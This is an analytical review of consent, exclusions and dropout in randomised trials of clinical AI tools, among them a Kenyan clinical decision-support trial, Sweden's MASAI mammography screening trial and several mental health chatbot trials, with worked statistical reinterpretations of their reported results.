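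When an officer refuses, the trial loses all their patients. It lost 570 patients because they saw officers outside the trial, more than the 322 who refused for themselves. The officers' refusals don't bias the comparison if they come before randomisation, but the result may not apply to officers who dislike AI. The diagram starts with the 103 officers recruited and doesn't show how many declined.

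### How much the officers used the AI

AI Consult ran automatically, so the trial has no non-starters. Officers could still ignore every message, and Agweyu and colleagues don't report how often officers read the advice. Their only measure of use comes from the panel's review of 1,000 consultations with a red signal. Officers followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284.

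So officers acted on at least some of the advice in 77% of these red-signal cases. That figure can't be applied to the whole AI arm, because a red signal is the hardest to ignore and most consultations may not have had one. The panel rated 92% of the red-signal advice as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A configuration error also gave some officers in the control arm access to the AI, which led to 45 protocol violations.

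### A result that depends on the adjustment

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a diagnosis missed. Before adjustment, failure was slightly more common in the AI arm (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than in the control arm (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

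The adjustment can reverse the direction of the effect because the arms were unevenly distributed across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI arm and 401 in the control arm, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, an unadjusted comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The AI improved the officers' notes, and the panel was more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI arm.

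Loss to follow-up was about twice as high in the AI arm (1.2% against 0.6%). If patients were independent of each other, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 1,000 trials, though clustering makes it more likely. Agweyu and colleagues analysed only people with a known outcome, reasoning that few were missing, but 90 missing people is a lot compared with 196 failures. If every missing patient in the AI arm had failed and none in the control arm had, the raw failure rates would be 3.4% and 2.0%. If only the missing control patients had failed, the rates would be 2.1% and 2.6%. Neither extreme is likely. If 10% of the missing patients in both arms had failed, five times the usual rate, the gap between the arms would hardly change.

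The exclusions are harder to defend. The 254 patients who saw several officers from the same arm could only have belonged to that arm, so there was no obvious need to drop them. Another 306 saw officers from both arms, and the researchers could have kept them in the first officer's arm. People who see two officers may well have more complicated illnesses. According to the methods section, patients with this kind of deviation stayed in the intention-to-treat analysis, but the flow diagram shows them being removed before it. The "per-protocol" analysis, which normally drops people whose treatment departed from the plan, has only 33 fewer patients than the intention-to-treat analysis, all in the control arm.

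### Sweden: a letter, a text message and a chance to opt out

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested software that analyses breast X-rays within Sweden's national screening programme. Normally two radiologists read each examination. In the AI arm, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, in the riskier examinations, marks on suspicious areas.

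In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that women learned of the study through the screening invitation and text message reminders, with a link to a website in Swedish and English. Women who did not want to take part had to say so at the screening visit, and then got the usual double reading. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority waived written consent.

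Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the final numbers in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 (about one in 600) opted out. After staff had taken the X-rays, the hospital's image system randomised the other 105,934 women, 53,052 to the AI arm and 52,882 to the control arm. Neither the women nor the staff taking the X-rays knew who was in which arm.

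This order rules out the bias that the Kenyan diagram leaves open, because each woman had already passed up the chance to opt out before she was assigned to an arm. The protection comes from the timing, so written consent before allocation would also provide it, but an opt-out offered to women who already knew their arm would not.

The researchers excluded 19 women afterwards, nine from the AI arm and ten from the control arm. Nine of the 19 had declined to come back for a repeat X-ray after a technical problem, and five turned out to have lymphoma rather than breast cancer. Two had incomplete examinations, one had no final decision on record, one already had breast cancer and had been invited by mistake, and one withdrew consent. The researchers removed all personal data of anyone who withdrew.

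The software failed to process 342 examinations in the AI arm (0.6%), and these women got the standard double reading instead. Because of how the system was set up, it also re-randomised repeat X-rays, so 26 women in the AI arm had a repeat read without AI and 30 in the control arm had one read with it. All these women were analysed in their original arms, so the result covers the whole service, including software failures. Hernström and colleagues don't report the causes of the failures, so a reader can't tell whether the software failed more often for some groups of women.

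Unlike the Kenyan officers, all 16 radiologists could read for both arms, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which arm's X-rays to read. This spreads each radiologist's skill over both arms, but what they learn from the AI may carry over to their reading without it. Neither paper describes asking the radiologists for consent.

### Why two more cancers would have mattered

Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI arm and 262 in the control arm, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI arm. Detecting more cancers is useful only if it prevents later harm, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round.

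*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the control arm, or 82 and 93 women. The ratio is 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI as no worse if the upper limit stayed below 1.20, which it narrowly did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase.

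Two more interval cancers in the AI arm would have pushed the upper limit to about 1.21 and changed the conclusion on the main outcome, in a trial of more than 100,000 women. The nine women excluded from that arm are very unlikely to have affected the conclusion, since at the usual rate they would have had 0.014 interval cancers in total. If 1% of the AI arm had been lost to follow-up, as in Kenya, about 530 women would have been missing and the result would have been open to doubt. The Swedish researchers avoided this by following women up through the cancer registry, whereas the Kenyan researchers had to reach patients by phone.

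### Complete records or individual choice

| | Kenyan clinics | Swedish screening |
|---|---|---|
| How patients gave consent | In writing, to a research assistant | By not opting out |
| When consent was settled | After the officers' arms were fixed | Before randomisation |
| Came to the service | 17,626 | 106,106 |
| Not eligible | 6,713 (38%) | None |
| Refused or opted out | 322 (3.0% of the eligible) | 172 (0.2%) |
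| Analysed | 9,347 (53% of those who came) | 105,915 (99.8%) |

Lång and colleagues count the lack of exclusions and the few opt-outs as a strength, because they made the trial closely resemble real screening. Including nearly everyone also matters ethically, because a screening service will use the result to decide how to read everyone's X-rays, including those of people who don't sign research forms. If the trial leaves those people out, they bear the risk of a tool that wasn't tested on them.

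Scale matters too. The researchers needed 100,000 women because interval cancers are so rare. In Lawrence and colleagues' survey about note-taking software, 55% of patients agreed after a full description. At that rate, the Swedish researchers would have had to ask about 190,000 women to enrol as many as they did. (The Kenyan refusal rate suggests that face-to-face requests can do much better, but they also require staff in every waiting room.)

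The argument for asking each person for consent is that a low opt-out rate doesn't show that everyone else agreed. Only 0.2% of the women opted out, but some of the others may not have read the letter or may have felt awkward about objecting at the visit. The trial also changed the women's care. Among the first 80,000, 92% of those in the AI arm had one radiologist read their X-rays instead of two. The researchers planned a safety check and could have stopped the trial if the AI arm's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Still, some women would have wanted to decide for themselves whether to give up the second reader.

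Campbell and colleagues raise a related ethical concern, that patients in cluster trials often can't choose whether to be randomised. Written consent gave the Kenyan patients less choice than it seems to. Recruiters told them that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but the tool was switched on for each officer, not for each patient. A patient who refused would presumably still have seen the same officer with the same AI running, and refusing would only have kept their data out of the research. The Swedish women had to opt out on their own initiative, but those who did avoided the AI.

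Opt-out trials could at least measure how informed their participants are. Researchers could phone a few hundred women after screening and ask whether they knew about the study and knew they could refuse. If most did, the low opt-out rate would be much better evidence that women agreed to take part.

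## Dropout over weeks of use: trials of mental health chatbots

Patients finished with PreA in under four minutes. People using a chatbot to treat depression have to come back several times a week, often for a month or more, so they have many more chances to stop. CONSORT-AI's developers thought their guideline might need to be revisited for this kind of "AI as therapy".

Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, pooled 41 randomised trials of mental health chatbots. They searched for trials in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 29 of the 41 tested chatbots that followed scripted rules. On average, 21.8% of people in the chatbot arms dropped out. Dropout was 18.1% in trials of up to eight weeks and 26.6% in longer ones. Earlier reviews put dropout from individual psychotherapy for depression with a human therapist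 at about 20%.

Thirteen trials lost at most 10% of the participants in their chatbot arm, and six lost more than half. Jabir and colleagues estimated that 94% of the variation between trials reflects real differences rather than chance (the I² statistic). A new trial could therefore lose far more or far less than the average of 22%. The true average may also be higher, because small, short trials with heavy losses seem to be missing from the published record.

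Jabir and colleagues counted people as lost if they did not complete the end-of-treatment assessment, whether or not they had stopped using the chatbot. The 21.8% therefore measures missing outcomes, and the share of people who stopped using the chatbots could be much larger.

### A mislabelled odds ratio

Jabir and colleagues used odds ratios to compare dropout between arms. The odds of dropping out are the number who drop out divided by the number who stay. If 18% of a control arm drops out, the odds are 18 ÷ 82, or 0.22. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both arms.

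The paper gives 1.22 for short trials (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.50) and 1.33 for longer ones (1.08 to 1.65), but calls them "log odds ratios". A log odds ratio is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, so no difference would be 0 instead of 1. The label matters a lot:

- If 1.22 is an ordinary odds ratio, the odds in the chatbot arm are 0.22 × 1.22 = 0.27, which means that 21% drop out, compared with 18% of the control arm.
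- If 1.22 is a logarithm, the odds ratio is about 3.4, and 43% drop out.

The figures are almost certainly ordinary odds ratios, not their logarithms. Jabir and colleagues interpret them by comparing them with 1, and the confidence limits are spaced as expected for odds ratios. The upper limit of 1.50 is 1.23 times the estimate, and the estimate is 1.23 times the lower limit. The limits for a log odds ratio would instead be the same distance above and below the estimate.

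On this reading, the short trials don't clearly show that chatbots lose more people, because the confidence interval includes 1. The abstract nevertheless states that chatbot users were more likely to drop out in both short and longer trials. Jabir and colleagues found a higher short-term odds ratio of 1.27 (1.04 to 1.54) when they removed one outlying trial, but a result that depends on that removal is weak evidence. The evidence from longer trials is firmer, with an odds ratio of 1.33 and a loss of 27% in the chatbot arm, which imply a loss of about 21% in the control arm.

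### Why people stay on a waiting list

In 18 of the 41 trials, the control arm was a waiting list, whose members usually get the chatbot after the trial. This gives them a reason to stay in touch with the researchers and answer the questionnaires. People in the chatbot arm already have what they signed up for, and can leave if they don't like it.

The short trials fit this explanation. In the 11 with a waiting list, the odds ratio was 1.52, which would turn an 18% loss in the control arm into 25% in the chatbot arm. In the seven where the control arm got something else to do, such as self-help material, it was 0.96, or almost no difference. (The paper's closing paragraph states this finding the wrong way round.)

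*Long-Term Effectiveness of Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy on Major Depressive Disorder* reports a Chinese trial of an online course, not a chatbot. Only 10 of the 158 people on the waiting list dropped out in eight weeks. When the researchers then offered the course to the other 148, 108 began it, 20 declined, 15 registered but never started, and five no longer had enough symptoms to qualify. Many people who stayed on the waiting list therefore did not go on to use the treatment. The researchers also excluded seven people in the immediate-treatment arm who never started the course, the same one-sided exclusion as in the invented chatbot trial.

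How much unequal losses flatter a chatbot depends on who leaves. For an average score, the error from looking only at those who stayed is:

error = share lost × (average improvement of those who stayed − average improvement of those who left)

Suppose a chatbot has no effect, 25% of the people assigned to it drop out, and those who leave improve by 4 points less on a depression scale than those who stay. The average improvement among those who stay is then 1 point higher than the average for the whole arm. If 18% of the waiting list drops out for unrelated reasons, such as moving house, its average is correct, and the chatbot appears to have a 1-point benefit. If the people who leave the waiting list also improve by 4 points less than those who stay, its average is 0.72 points too high, and the false benefit falls to 0.28 points. The gap in dropout rates therefore matters less than whether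 people leave the two arms for different reasons.

Jabir and colleagues recommend giving the control arm regular mood questionnaires or a version of the app without the conversation. *Safety and User Experience* reports a two-week, double-blind trial with a control of this kind. It assigned 81 people to a generative AI version of the chatbot Woebot and 79 to a rule-based version. Giving both arms a chatbot removes the incentive to wait, but as in the P&P Care trial, the comparison can't show whether either version is better than no treatment.

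### Features that went with lower dropout

Jabir and colleagues also compared dropout by trial feature. Among the longer trials, those that added human support lost about a fifth of the chatbot arm, and those without it lost about a third. Trials of chatbots with a symptom tracker lost 16%, compared with 33% for the rest. In short trials, chatbots that taught mindfulness lost 30% and the others lost 9%. Across all lengths, trials that let people enrol in person lost 15%, compared with 28% for those that enrolled people only remotely. Payments and reminders made no clear difference.

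Nobody randomised these features, so other differences between the trials could explain the results. Trials of chatbots with no face or avatar lost 30% of their participants, compared with 10% in trials of chatbots with an animated or filmed character. But 14 of the 15 trials of chatbots without a face tested one German programme, Deprexis, or something based on it, so this mostly compares Deprexis with everything else. Trials on desktop or laptop computers lost very few people, but several took place in a laboratory. In most of the longer trials with human support, participants were already seeing a therapist and may have stayed because of the therapist.

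Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The main analysis tests 18 features separately in short and long trials, making 36 comparisons, and about two of these would look statistically significant even if no feature affected dropout. Three were still significant after Jabir and colleagues excluded groups of fewer than five trials. Of these, the result for symptom trackers (p = 0.003) is the hardest to attribute to chance.

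### Three words for leaving

Reviews use "dropout" and "attrition" differently, which makes them harder to compare. Tandon, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*, reviewed 23 randomised trials of mostly digital programmes adapted to participants' language or culture. They define dropout as not finishing the programme, attrition as loss to follow-up, and adherence as the share of sessions completed. Jabir and colleagues use "attrition" and "dropout" interchangeably.

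The share of participants who do not finish a programme can differ widely from the share lost to follow-up in the same trial. In a US programme for American Indian and Alaska Native people with drug or alcohol problems, 49% did not finish but 31% were lost to follow-up. In a Swedish programme for Kurdish people with depression, 28% did not finish but 44% were lost to follow-up. The review by Tandon and colleagues uses "attrition" and "dropout" inconsistently. It gives 87% as the highest attrition rate and 66% as the highest dropout rate in its results, but 87% as the highest dropout rate in its discussion.

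Nine of the 23 trials did not report adherence, so readers can't tell whether a disappointing result means that the programme doesn't work or that few people used it.

### Therabot: six hours of use

Chatbots that generate their own replies have had far fewer trials. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College (106 people), or a waiting list (104 people). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) introduces it as a trial of 106 people, omitting the control arm.

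For four weeks, the app prompted participants every day to use Therabot. In the chatbot arm, 95% used it at least once, compared with 28% of those randomised in Google's app trial. Therabot participants sent an average of 260 messages and spent an average of 6.18 hours with it, or about 13 minutes a day. These averages could reflect steady use by everyone or heavy use by half the participants. The average of 24 days of use is harder to interpret, because the maximum was 60 days and the treatment lasted only 28.

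After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The difference is 3.5 points. Dartmouth's headline figure, a 51% average fall in depression symptoms, describes only the people who had Therabot. The waiting-list group improved 43% as much, so a good part of that fall would probably have happened without Therabot.

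Dropout alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.5 points. Even if a quarter of the Therabot arm had been missing, and the waiting list's losses had been unrelated to outcome, those who stayed in the Therabot arm would have had to improve by 14 points more than those who left to produce that gap. The waiting list is the bigger problem, because its members got no chatbot, no daily prompts and no attention from staff. During the trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate chatbot replies 13 times. The gap includes any effects of the chatbot, the prompts and the staff attention, and Heinz and colleagues want future trials to use an active control.

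### Kai: equal losses in three arms

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with distressed university students in Israel. The trial assigned 336 students to a chatbot called Kai, 331 to in-person group therapy and 328 to a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen by 2.15 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, and depression by 1.99 points more. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the arms.

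Kai also beat group therapy on anxiety by 2.17 points, almost the same as its lead over the waiting list, so group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety in this trial. Shoshani, chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, suggests in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* that a weekly group may not have been enough during a long period of stress in Israel.

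The intention-to-treat analysis covers all 995 students, but according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, about 35% of each group were missing at the follow-up three months later. Any result for all 995 at that follow-up depends on assumptions about roughly 350 people. The similar losses make bias in the comparison with the waiting list less likely, though students could still have left the groups for different reasons. If 35% were also missing at 12 weeks, and those students gained nothing from Kai, its advantage over the waiting list on anxiety would shrink from 2.15 points to 1.4.

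Students used Kai about three days a week, and 61% were still active in week 12. Those who used it more also improved more, which HCPLive's interview presents as a sign that engagement matters. That may be right, but students who were already feeling better may have been more willing to keep chatting. The trial randomised access to Kai, not the amount of use, so it can't show whether greater use led to the improvement.

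### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot. The trial lasted three weeks, and participants in both chatbot arms were to complete nine sessions.

| | ChatMind | ChatGPT | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 44 | 60 | 43 |
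| Completed all sessions | 17 (39%) | 38 (63%) | |
| Answered the final survey | 28 (64%) | 36 (60%) | 28 (65%) |
| Counted as dropouts | 29 (66%) | 28 (47%) | 19 (44%) |
| Extra fall in depression score, compared with no chatbot | 2.67 | 2.47 | |

The dropouts can't just be the people who missed the final survey. Of the 44 people in the ChatMind arm, 28 answered the survey and 29 were counted as dropouts, so at least 13 dropouts answered it. Kuta and colleagues don't define the dropout row. It may include people who skipped sessions, but that wouldn't explain the dropouts in the control arm, which had no sessions. The researchers found signs of unequal dropout in these counts (p = 0.08) and therefore made intention-to-treat their main analysis. But it is missing surveys that can bias the result, and those were about equally common in all three arms.

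The session counts aren't quite comparable. The researchers tracked ChatMind sessions through a promo code, while ChatGPT users confirmed each week that they had done their sessions. Some of the gap between 39% and 63% could come from ChatGPT users overreporting, and some from the extra step of getting the code.

It is also unclear whether the first losses came before or after randomisation. According to the abstract, 185 people were randomised and 147 of them filled in the first questionnaire, but according to the methods section only those 147 were randomised. If the abstract is right and the arms began equal, ChatMind and the control arm each lost about 18 people before the first questionnaire and the ChatGPT arm lost about two. If the methods section is right, the uneven arm sizes could easily be due to chance.

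Someone ten years older had about 40% lower odds of answering the final survey, and people who felt more positive about AI were more likely to answer. The statistical model adjusts for age but not for attitude to AI. If the sceptics who left also benefited less, the estimated benefit is too large. If the 16 people missing from the ChatMind arm gained nothing, its advantage on depression would be about 1.7 points instead of 2.67. Both figures are below the smallest change that matters to patients, which Kuta and colleagues put at about 3.3 points.

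ChatMind's lead is 0.47 standard deviations of the baseline scores. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a similar average effect on depression, 0.40 across ten trials, but no effect on anxiety across eight trials. Some individual trials also found no benefit, such as one on anxiety and depression around childbirth covered by Shroff (2026) in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*.

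ChatMind was only 0.19 points ahead of ChatGPT in the intention-to-treat analysis. Among participants who completed the study, ChatGPT was slightly ahead on depression. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Some trials still report results only for participants who finished. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) describes a 30-day pilot in which researchers randomised 45 students, 15 to each of three ways of learning mindfulness skills, and analysed the 42 who finished. The three who dropped out were all in the two chatbot arms, and the third arm used a website. Three people are too few to show that the chatbots caused the dropout, but each person is about 7% of an arm of 15.
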